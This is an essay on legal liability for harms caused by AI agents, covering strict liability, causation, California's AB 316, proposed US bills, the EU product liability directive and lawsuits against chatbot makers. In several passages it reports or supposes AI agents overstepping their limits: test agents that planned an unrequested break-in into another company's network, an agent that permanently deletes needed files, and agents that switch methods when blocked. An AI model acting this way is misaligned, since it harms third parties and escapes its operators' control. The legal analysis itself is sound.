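A drawback of Shavell's argument is that victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, for example by changing a leaked password. Courts can reduce careless victims' damages, but that doesn't deter victims who take reasonable care from exposing themselves to the risk too often.

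None of these figures depends on whether the agent has intentions. The 1% is the chance of a malfunction if it has none, and the chance that it decides to do something harmful if it does. Either way, the operator decides whether to take that chance, and strict liability gives her the same reason not to take it.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. In a negligence case, a court looks for a specific precaution the company should have taken. But the most valuable precaution may be several more years of safety research, or a decision not to release the system, and a jury would struggle to judge either. Strict liability gives the company a reason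 to take such precautions without a court having to identify them.

Weil's more unusual proposal concerns disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A company has no more financial reason to prevent a loss of ten trillion dollars than one of a hundred billion if either would bankrupt it. Weil would therefore use punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can still pay, to charge it for having risked a larger disaster.

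Suppose each release of a certain kind carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for an expected cost of $10 million per release. If one release in a hundred leads to a minor incident that reveals the same danger, a court could add $1 billion to the damages for each incident. The company would then pay an average of $10 million per release in added damages, which would give it a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger.

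Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. His proposal is therefore neutral about AI minds, since no court would have to find malice in the company or its model. It also removes the usual justification for punitive damages, which is that the defendant deserves them. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the minor incident in the example did a million dollars of damage, Weil's award would be a thousand times the compensation. A judge would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates of such chances differ by several orders of magnitude.

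One objection to strict liability in general is that it can discourage innovation that benefits other people. Suppose the monitored overnight run also produces free software worth 12 to others. Society would then gain 5 from the run, but the operator would still expect to lose 7 and would cancel it, because she has to pay for the harm to others and earns nothing from the software. That is a reason to subsidize useful research, though subsidies are slow and governments are not always good at choosing what to fund. The objection is much weaker for a company that can charge customers for most of the value it creates.

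Insolvency causes more trouble for the theory. An operator with only 50 in assets cannot pay 1,500, so monitoring reduces her expected liability only from 1.5 to 0.5. Monitoring costs 2, so she runs the agent without it, and society is worse off by 35. Strict liability is effective against her only if she must insure, which is why Weil favours compulsory insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for the harm will ask about monitoring before it sells her a policy.

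But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for autonomous agents. Many losses may also occur at once, because a flaw in one model exists in every copy. Some states, including California, do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so compulsory insurance there could not cover the part of Weil's scheme that deals with catastrophes.

Pearson (2026) draws a different conclusion from the unpredictability of AI models and proposes a "negligence shield" for end users, arguing that the models are too complex and change too quickly for existing forms of liability. Developers could still be strictly liable under this approach, since someone who uses an agent to book a holiday knows far less about its failures than the company that trained it. The Future of Life Institute's bill likewise exempts both users and businesses that merely build on a model, though they could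 still be liable under other laws.

### When someone else's choice ends responsibility

A claimant who relies on strict liability still has to prove causation, which takes more than showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant. For example, Fletcher's mine would not have flooded without Rylands's parents, but the law would not treat them as having caused the flood.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of where responsibility stops in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a second man, acting on his own, pours petrol on them, the second man caused it, even though the fire also needed the cigarette. For Hart and Honoré, the first person's responsibility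 normally ends with what lawyers call an intervening act, which here means a free, deliberate and informed human act that aims at the harm.

English courts apply a similar idea to the rule in *Rylands*. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), someone blocked a washbasin on an upper floor of a Melbourne office building and left the tap running. The flood ruined a tenant's stock below. The landlord was not liable, partly because a stranger had caused the flood maliciously.

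A developer could therefore argue that its agent resembles the man with the petrol. This argument would rely on Cappelen and Dever's view, while the victim's lawyers would rely on Keshet's view that the agent makes no choices and is like the breeze. The same developer, if charged with hacking, would instead rely on Keshet's view.

Even if AI agents have intentions, the developer must also prove that the agent's act was informed. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and if they believed it, they did not choose to harm a real company. The act must also be free and independent of the person who acted first, but an agent working on a task that its operator set looks more like someone carrying out an assignment than like a passer-by with a can of petrol. *Rickards* concerned a stranger, and a company that trained the agent and switched it on will have difficulty presenting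 the agent as one.

OpenAI's agents are the strongest example for the argument, because they planned their attack themselves and nobody had asked for it. If a court believed that the agents had intentions and understood what they were doing, it could find that the attack was deliberate and informed. Whether it was also free would depend on how much weight the court gave to the training that shaped the agents' goals.

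American law has a way to avoid this inquiry. Under the third Restatement, when "a force of nature or an independent act" also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The same test applies whether the other cause is a natural force or a person acting deliberately. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to conceal the theft. Alaska's supreme court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable. Storing explosives is dangerous because they may explode, and the harm resulted from that risk even though the thieves set off the explosion on purpose.

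Suppose a legislature makes developers strictly liable because their agents may do harmful things that no human told them to do. If an agent then breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, the harm results from the risk that justified the rule. The developer is liable for the same reason whether the break-in is called a malfunction or a choice, so the rule is stable in the sense defined earlier.

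Not every court would use this test. Under the second Restatement, which many states still follow, a defendant is strictly liable even when the harm is caused by the unexpected "innocent, negligent or reckless" conduct of a third person, the action of an animal or a force of nature. The list doesn't include deliberate conduct, so a defendant in those states could have a reason to argue that its AI agent acted on purpose, although it would first have to persuade the court that software can be a third person.

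A statute can also bar the argument directly. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had made the decision alone, had surprised its designers or departed from their plans, or had "characteristics of intelligence, understanding, or intent". A court would therefore not need to decide whether the model had intentions to reject that defence. The bill still relies on causation to limit liability. It excludes developers whose contribution was too remote, and a company that releases a model's weights is liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years.

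Intervening acts by humans are a separate problem, because nobody doubts that humans have intentions. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, warns that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate misuse or alteration of a model as an intervening cause that shields the developer from liability. The victims could then sue only the criminal, who may have little money. The third Restatement's test helps the victims if the risk of misuse was one of the reasons for regulating the developer, as the risk of theft was in the Alaska case.

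### California's Assembly Bill 316

California has already barred the defence that an AI system acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not impose strict liability, so claimants must still prove whatever their claim requires, which is often negligence.

Defendants had hardly tried the defence that California's AB 316 bars, which is that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no successful use of it and only one attempt, in a Canadian case. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

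According to the news report that the Senate committee quotes, the airline called its chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. But in the ruling itself, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes at length, the tribunal describes this as what the airline's argument amounted to "in effect". It rejected the argument because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), a German court took a similar approach in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were above all an expression of the company's own business activities.

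Part (a) of the California statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that affect physical or virtual environments. A court can apply this definition by looking at what a system does. The definition mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", but such an objective could be a score that the system's designers want it to maximize.

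Part (b) applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused a harm and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it. The claim that the AI caused the harm autonomously "shall not be a defense", which prevents a judge from deciding the case on that ground. The defendant also "may not assert" it, which should keep the defendant's lawyer from putting it to a jury that might find it persuasive.

For example, a landlord in the mountain town of Truckee uses an AI agent to manage the heating in a block of flats and tells it to reduce the gas bill. One night in January the agent turns off the boiler, and an elderly tenant develops hypothermia. She sues the landlord for negligence. He cannot argue in his defence that the agent made the decision by itself.

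Part (c) still lets him present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". He could show that the tenant had left a window open, or that the boiler had failed before the agent sent its command. He could also show that the agent had run for two winters without letting the temperature fall below 18°C, and that its manual said it could not turn the boiler off.

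The evidence about the two winters comes close to the defence that part (b) bars. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. According to the Assembly committee, the Assembly's judiciary committee had earlier written that the bill sought to rule out the claim that an AI system acted unforeseeably. But both committees were analysing a version without part (c). The trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill might shut out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and the enacted text allows evidence about all three. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to Governor Gavin Newsom, says that Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

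The independence of an AI system can help a defendant wherever liability depends on foresight. How much it helps depends on how precisely the court describes the harm. Courts usually require foresight only of the general kind of harm, and anyone could predict that an agent told to save gas might make a flat too cold, even if few people would predict that this agent would turn off this boiler on this night. Each publicized incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. Kajunju's argument about repeated break-ins was too weak to prove that a company knew about a particular intrusion, but it is much stronger as evidence that a harm was foreseeable.

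The last line of part (c) preserves "other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity". The landlord could use it to blame the software company for an update that removed the temperature limit. Under California law, each defendant pays damages for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault. If a jury could assign part of the fault to the agent, nobody would pay that part, because, as the Children's Advocacy Institute points out, an AI system has no insurance or bank account. On an award of a million dollars for pain and suffering, a 40% share for the agent would cost the tenant $400,000.

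The text gives the landlord little support for treating the agent as an "entity". Part (a) calls artificial intelligence a system, and the statute uses "artificial intelligence" wherever it means the machine. The phrase "any other person or entity" most naturally refers to others like the defendant, namely people and organizations that can be sued. Giving the agent a share of the fault would also partly restore the defence that part (b) abolishes, because it would reduce the damages the landlord owes.

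California's supreme court rejected a similar attempt in *Richards v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), where an asbestos company tried to reduce its share of liability by blaming the tobacco companies whose cigarettes the claimant had smoked. The court reasoned that, under a statute then in force, the tobacco companies had committed no legal wrong by selling cigarettes. Software has no legal duties to breach, so the same reasoning should prevent a defendant from assigning it a share of liability. This doesn't depend on whether the software has intentions, and would change only if a legislature gave AI systems legal duties.

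The bar in part (b) therefore gives the same result on either assumption about AI minds. The Assembly committee justified it by saying that AI systems "are not responsible actors; they are tools used by human beings", but someone who accepts that AI agents have intentions may doubt that they are merely tools. The Children's Advocacy Institute gives a better reason, which is that without the bar, injured people would have nobody to recover from, and developers and users would have less reason to be careful. Its letter compares the defendant to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. Dogs seem to have intentions, so the comparison holds even if AI agents have them too.

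### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new AI regulation. But few precedents establish who pays for the damage that a rogue agent does, or how careful its developer has to be. The developer and the user can also blame each other, because both influence what the agent does.

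Two drafts in Congress would put more responsibility on developers. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. In her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, she presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harms their agents cause. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face was such a third party because it had no part in OpenAI's test.

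A law can make such claims easier by removing the need to prove carelessness, or by keeping negligence and making the developer prove that it was careful. Under the second approach, the developer could still win by showing that it took good precautions, and the activity-level problem would remain. Under either approach, the developer could still argue that an intervening act relieves it of liability, unless the law ruled that out.

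The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is mainly a safety law. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), call its liability regime "ambitious" and say it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

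The word "unintended" presumably refers to what the developer intended, and on that reading the rule would cover the Hugging Face break-in whether or not the agents meant to do it. But if a statute did not specify whose intention counts, a defendant could argue that its model had acted intentionally and that the provision therefore did not apply. The drafters could prevent this by writing "actions that the developer did not intend".

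Neither bill was law in early December 2026.

### Strict liability crimes

Legislatures sometimes go further and allow punishment without proof of fault. *United States v. Park* (1975) arose after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. John Park, the company's president, had assigned the problem to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for a minor offence under the federal food and drug law, for which he was fined $250. The prosecution did not have to prove that he intended or knew about the contamination, only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct it and that he failed to do so.

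A similar offence for AI might apply to the officer in charge of testing when an agent enters someone else's computer. The prosecutor would prove the entry and the officer's authority over the test, neither of which depends on what the agent intended. Park could have escaped conviction by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation. The AI officer's lawyer would make the same defence, arguing that nobody can control what an autonomous agent chooses to do. The prosecutor would answer that the officer could have decided not to run the test.

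*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Krook is concerned about agents that hire people through online labour platforms to do physical jobs. An agent with a lawful goal might pay one person to copy a key and another to collect a parcel, without either knowing that they are taking part in a burglary. The user did not ask for a crime either, and the law does not treat the agent as capable of a guilty mind. Krook would fill this gap in liability partly with strict liability for users and hired workers, limited to risks that are common knowledge.

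Punishing the courier seems unfair, because he did what couriers do every day. If the risk was common knowledge, a prosecutor could usually prove that he should have recognized it. A negligence offence would therefore catch most of the same people without convicting anyone who had taken reasonable care. Strict liability is easier to justify for a developer, which chose to enter a dangerous business, can afford legal advice and can change how its product works.

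Strict liability is still open to the objection that it is unfair. A conviction expresses blame, so convicting someone who took every reasonable precaution misrepresents what they did. The US Supreme Court recognized this in Morissette v. United States. It accepted that legislatures may drop the requirement of intention for "public welfare offences", such as selling impure food, where the penalties are usually small and a conviction does little damage to a person's reputation, but it refused to extend that approach to theft.

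Penalties for strict liability offences are not always small. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an Iowa egg company pleaded guilty to the same kind of offence as Park. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated, but a judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

Hacking is closer to theft than to selling impure food, because a conviction for it marks someone as a criminal in the ordinary sense. A strict liability offence for AI developers would therefore be easier to defend if Congress kept it out of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gave it a name such as "failure to contain an AI system" and limited the penalty to a fine. The developer's guilt would not depend on whether the agent intended the break-in, or whether it could intend anything at all.

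## Product liability: judging the design instead of the mind

Legislatures would have to create most of the strict liability rules for AI described above, but one kind of strict liability already applies to anyone who sells a defective product. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck William Greenman on the forehead. California's supreme court held that he could recover from the manufacturer without proving that it had been careless, and other American courts soon followed. Greenman still had to prove that the tool was defective, and it was, because its screws were too weak to hold the parts in place. Someone who cuts a thumb on a saw that has no defect has no claim, because a saw must be sharp to work.

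If an AI agent is a product, as a power tool is, a court can examine how its developer built it without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

### Kinds of defect and tests for them

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) recognizes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its maker's design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, so that every unit has the same fault. It has a warning defect if it lacks instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

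AI models rarely have manufacturing defects, because every copy of a model contains the same numbers. Harmful behavior is better described as a design fault, since developers design a model by choosing its data and training methods, and the copy that misbehaved came from the same data and methods as all the others. A claimant could still argue that any agent that does something its developer never wanted has departed from its intended design and so has a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable for every unexpected harm. Developers usually cannot avoid liability for a design fault by warning users, because under the Restatement, a maker who could reasonably have designed a danger out of the product cannot just warn people about it.

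Courts have two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a safer design was feasible and would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost. The third Restatement adopts the risk-utility test and requires the claimant to identify the safer design. Florida's supreme court declined to impose that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test. California uses both tests, and under the risk-utility test the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

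### An agent that deletes a customer's records

A dental practice subscribes to an AI agent for office work, and the manager asks it to install new booking software by morning. The disk is too full, so the agent permanently deletes a folder called "old scans" that nobody has opened for two years, then installs the software. The folder held X-rays that the practice still needed, and replacing them costs $40,000.

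Suppose the developer has 10,000 such customers, and 20 of them lose records this way each year at the same average cost. The expected loss is $80 per customer per year. An expert witness for the practice compares the agent with three other designs.

| Design | Added cost per customer per year | Expected loss per customer per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | $12 | $8 | $20 |
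| A person approves every deletion | $300 | $4 | $304 |
| The agent cannot delete files | $150 | $0 | $150 |

Keeping deleted files for 30 days costs $12 and saves $72. If the developer could have built that version when it sold the agent, the design it sold is defective. The last two designs are safer still, but they cost far more than the additional harm they prevent, so the developer did not have to adopt them.

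Nothing in the table depends on whether the agent chose to sacrifice the X-rays or malfunctioned, but its persistence could change the figures. The agents that Gervais and Nay tested switched methods when something blocked them, and this one might empty the recovery folder to get the space it needs. If it did so in half of the cases that the 30-day rule would otherwise prevent, 11 customers a year would still lose their records, and the rule would save $36 instead of $72. The $36 is still three times the rule's cost. The expert can measure how often the agent empties the folder by running the task repeatedly, without any theory of what the agent wants.

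Suppose the developer had sold the safer version, and the practice was still one of the two customers a year who lost records. The practice would lose its case under the risk-utility test, because no other design would have prevented the loss at a reasonable cost. Design liability is therefore closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests. It also leaves Shavell's activity-level problem unsolved, because the developer doesn't pay for the accidents that remain.

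Under the consumer expectations test, the practice would argue that an ordinary customer does not expect an office agent to permanently destroy records without asking. That is probably true today. But if enough news reports made people wary of agents, a developer could argue that its product passes the test because customers now expect such accidents.

Applying product liability to AI systems faces another obstacle in the United States. A business usually has to rely on contract law rather than tort law to recover purely financial losses from a product, and judges disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

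### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products that go on the market or into service on or after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". People may be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect, so a product's reputation for being unsafe is less likely to protect its developer. Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Manufacturers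 can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within their control. A developer that can update its agent has that control.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and destruction of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. The dental practice would therefore get nothing for its X-rays. But if the same agent deleted fifteen years of family photographs while tidying a father's laptop, he could claim the cost of restoring them. He could claim for their sentimental value only if his country's law allows it.

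Hugging Face would have no claim under the Directive either, because it is a company. OpenAI was also testing its agents rather than supplying them to anyone, and a manufacturer has a complete defence if it has not put the product on the market or into service.

The father has to prove the defect, his loss and the causal link between them. Because it may be impossible to explain why a model with billions of parameters issued a particular command, the Directive makes this easier. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, the developer must disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of what the agent did. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the loss. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively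 difficult, he only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer could use the word "malfunction" to bring the dispute about AI minds into its rebuttal. In Keshet's example, a faulty thermometer malfunctions, while a person makes a mistake. The developer could argue that its agent did not malfunction, because the agent understood the request and decided that the photographs mattered less than the disk space. A court should reject this argument because the Directive is about the safety of the product, and an agent that destroys valuable files in ordinary use is unsafe whatever the reason. Even if the argument succeeded, the father would lose only one of several ways to establish the defect.

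A developer can also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence may help when a system surprises its makers, but, as with foreseeability, much depends on how broadly the court describes the defect. If the defect is that the agent could permanently delete files without asking, anyone could have discovered it. The relevant knowledge also includes what people learn while the developer still controls the product, so each new incident weakens the defence.

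Suppose instead that a criminal hid an instruction on a web page, and the agent read it and wiped the laptop. If a defect in the agent also contributed to the loss, the criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability. A court may reduce the award only for the father's own fault or the fault of a person for whom he is responsible. This rule also answers the argument that an agent's own choice is an intervening act. If the agent is only a product, the defect caused the damage through the agent's conduct. Even if a court somehow regarded the agent as a third party, the developer's liability would not fall.

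### How far the member states have got

The 27 EU member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Northern Ireland is outside the EU but must meet the same deadline, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*.

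Delay matters because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Spain missed the deadline, a father in Madrid would depend on existing Spanish law and on how far judges were willing to interpret it in line with the Directive.

National laws will also differ. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, an exclusion the Directive expressly permits. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for technically complex cases. The Directive does not expressly permit this difference, so courts may have to resolve it.

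### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether American courts will treat AI software as a product, because they have typically viewed software as a service. The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app and died by suicide in 2024. Judge Anne Conway was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she had to take Garcia's allegations as true.

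Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Courts generally do not treat ideas as products. In an earlier case Conway cited, a mother whose son had been stabbed by a video game player could not bring a product claim over the ideas in the game. But Garcia also complained that the app did not check users' ages, offered them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

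Her distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot's mannerisms, because they consist of words. It would be easier to apply to the dental practice's agent, since a command that wipes a folder does damage whether or not it expresses an idea. Google, defending a different suicide case in May 2026, argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to a claim about one sentence in one conversation, but it has less force against a claim about an age check that is missing from every conversation.

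In its defence, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech that users had a right to receive. Garcia replied that speech requires an intention to express something. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She quoted Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in an earlier case whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to a language model.

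If a higher court ruled that words are speech only when their producer means something by them, it would have to take a side in the dispute about AI minds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that language models' outputs are meaningless would help the claimant, and Cappelen and Dever's view that ChatGPT performs speech acts would help the company. The court could avoid the dispute by considering only the words' value to readers, or by limiting the claim to features such as age checks.

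Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia herself, not because anyone lacked an intention. In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the app was defective or an appeals court had reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, still treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending their analysis of design from social media to AI systems.

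### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products nationwide and let injured individuals, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue in federal court. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as in committee in June 2026.

A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. Even a developer that took all possible care could be strictly liable for a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. If an agent habitually deleted files, the developer therefore could not argue that this behavior fell outside the design because nobody had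 planned it.

Under the bill, the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". This requirement applies to claims for careless design, but it is unclear whether it also applies to strict liability. A court could infer a defect from the circumstances if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident.

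It is unclear whether the bill would help the dental practice. It covers financial losses, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". But it lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, so a practice run as a company might have no claim. The defendant would normally be the developer. A business that deploys someone else's system is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and it can be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. "Intentionally misuses" refers to the business's intention, so a court would not need to examine the AI system's.

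### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The complaint includes two product claims, defective design and failure to warn, and relies on both tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, it alleges that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Under the risk-utility test, it alleges that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have used safer designs.

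The alternative designs Florida proposes are the weakest part of its claim. The state says OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without the features that cause harm, and that it should have listened to its own scientists and kept its safety teams. A jury could assess the first proposal if the state identified a feature and a replacement for it. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes two candidate features from the complaint: the chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users, and a memory of past conversations that was on by default. Keeping a safety team might well have led to a better product, but it is a management practice, and an expert cannot test it against ChatGPT.

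OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and by August 21 the judge had not decided whether to send it back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In September, Florida asked a state court for an emergency order restricting ChatGPT (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The suits allege violations of state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), so much of the argument will concern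 what the company told the public. The states also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which matters because product claims are poorly suited to agents that a company has not yet supplied to anyone.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Product law doesn't require perfection, but that doesn't rebut a claimant who can identify a feasible improvement. In a private suit over the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI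 Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Unlike Florida's product claims, one of its deception claims depends on whether AI systems have minds. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics through first-person pronouns and emotive language. If ChatGPT says "I want to help you", the statement is false only if ChatGPT has no such desire. Garcia's similar claim was safer because some Character.AI chatbots insisted that they were real people, which is false on any theory of AI minds.

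### Whether a bad choice is a defect

A design defect is a property of the product, and one bad decision is only evidence of it. A developer could argue that a capable agent that usually makes good decisions is no more defective than a competent person who sometimes chooses badly. To test this, an expert could restore the dental practice's disk to its earlier state and run the task 1,000 times. If the agent deleted the X-rays in 300 runs, ordinary testing would have revealed the tendency. If it deleted them in only one, the loss might be one of the rare accidents that remain even with a good design.

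Nobody can run such an experiment on a human employee. The experiment is only possible if the developer has kept the version of the model that caused the harm, but courts can order the developer to keep it once a claim is under way.

A high rate of deletion would not by itself show that the design is defective. If the practice's manager had labelled the folder "safe to delete", the agent would probably delete it in almost every run, and so would a careful assistant. The claimant still has to compare the agent's design with a better one.

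For the X-rays, the comparison was simple because the safer design changed what happened to deleted files and left the model alone. The comparison is much harder when the fault lies in the model's judgment. Suppose a medical chatbot gives one patient in 100,000 dangerous advice about mixing two drugs. The patient's expert witness might say that the developer should have used different training data. But nobody knows how that model would behave until someone trains it, which can cost millions of dollars. It might give better advice about those two drugs and worse advice about others.

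A competitor's model is easier to use as a comparison, but it may be safer only because it refuses to answer questions that patients need answered. Under the Directive, the existence of a better product also does not by itself make this one defective.

A chatbot's design is defective under the risk-utility test if an automatic check against a list of dangerous drug combinations would have caught its error for a few cents, even if the chatbot is safer than a human pharmacist. If pharmacists give dangerous advice to one patient in 20,000 and the chatbot to one in 100,000, its developer might point out that the chatbot is five times safer. That is a good reason to allow the chatbot on the market, but it does not settle a product liability claim.

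Because these comparisons are uncertain, many cases may depend on who has to make them. The US Senate bill would usually leave that to the patient. In California, the developer would have to justify its design once the patient had shown that the design caused the injury. The Directive falls between the two, since the patient has the burden of proof but can use the presumptions.

### Products with intentions

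The standard reasons for product liability apply to AI developers whether or not their agents have intentions, so they do not support the objection that an agent with intentions is no longer a product. Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the Greenman opinion, had set out these reasons in an earlier case about an exploding soda bottle. The manufacturer can anticipate some dangers and guard against others, and it can spread the cost of injuries through its prices, while the buyer cannot inspect how the product was made. Product liability would therefore still apply to agents with intentions if courts based it on the developer's control over the design, but that would be less secure if they based it on the claim that an agent is a mere thing.

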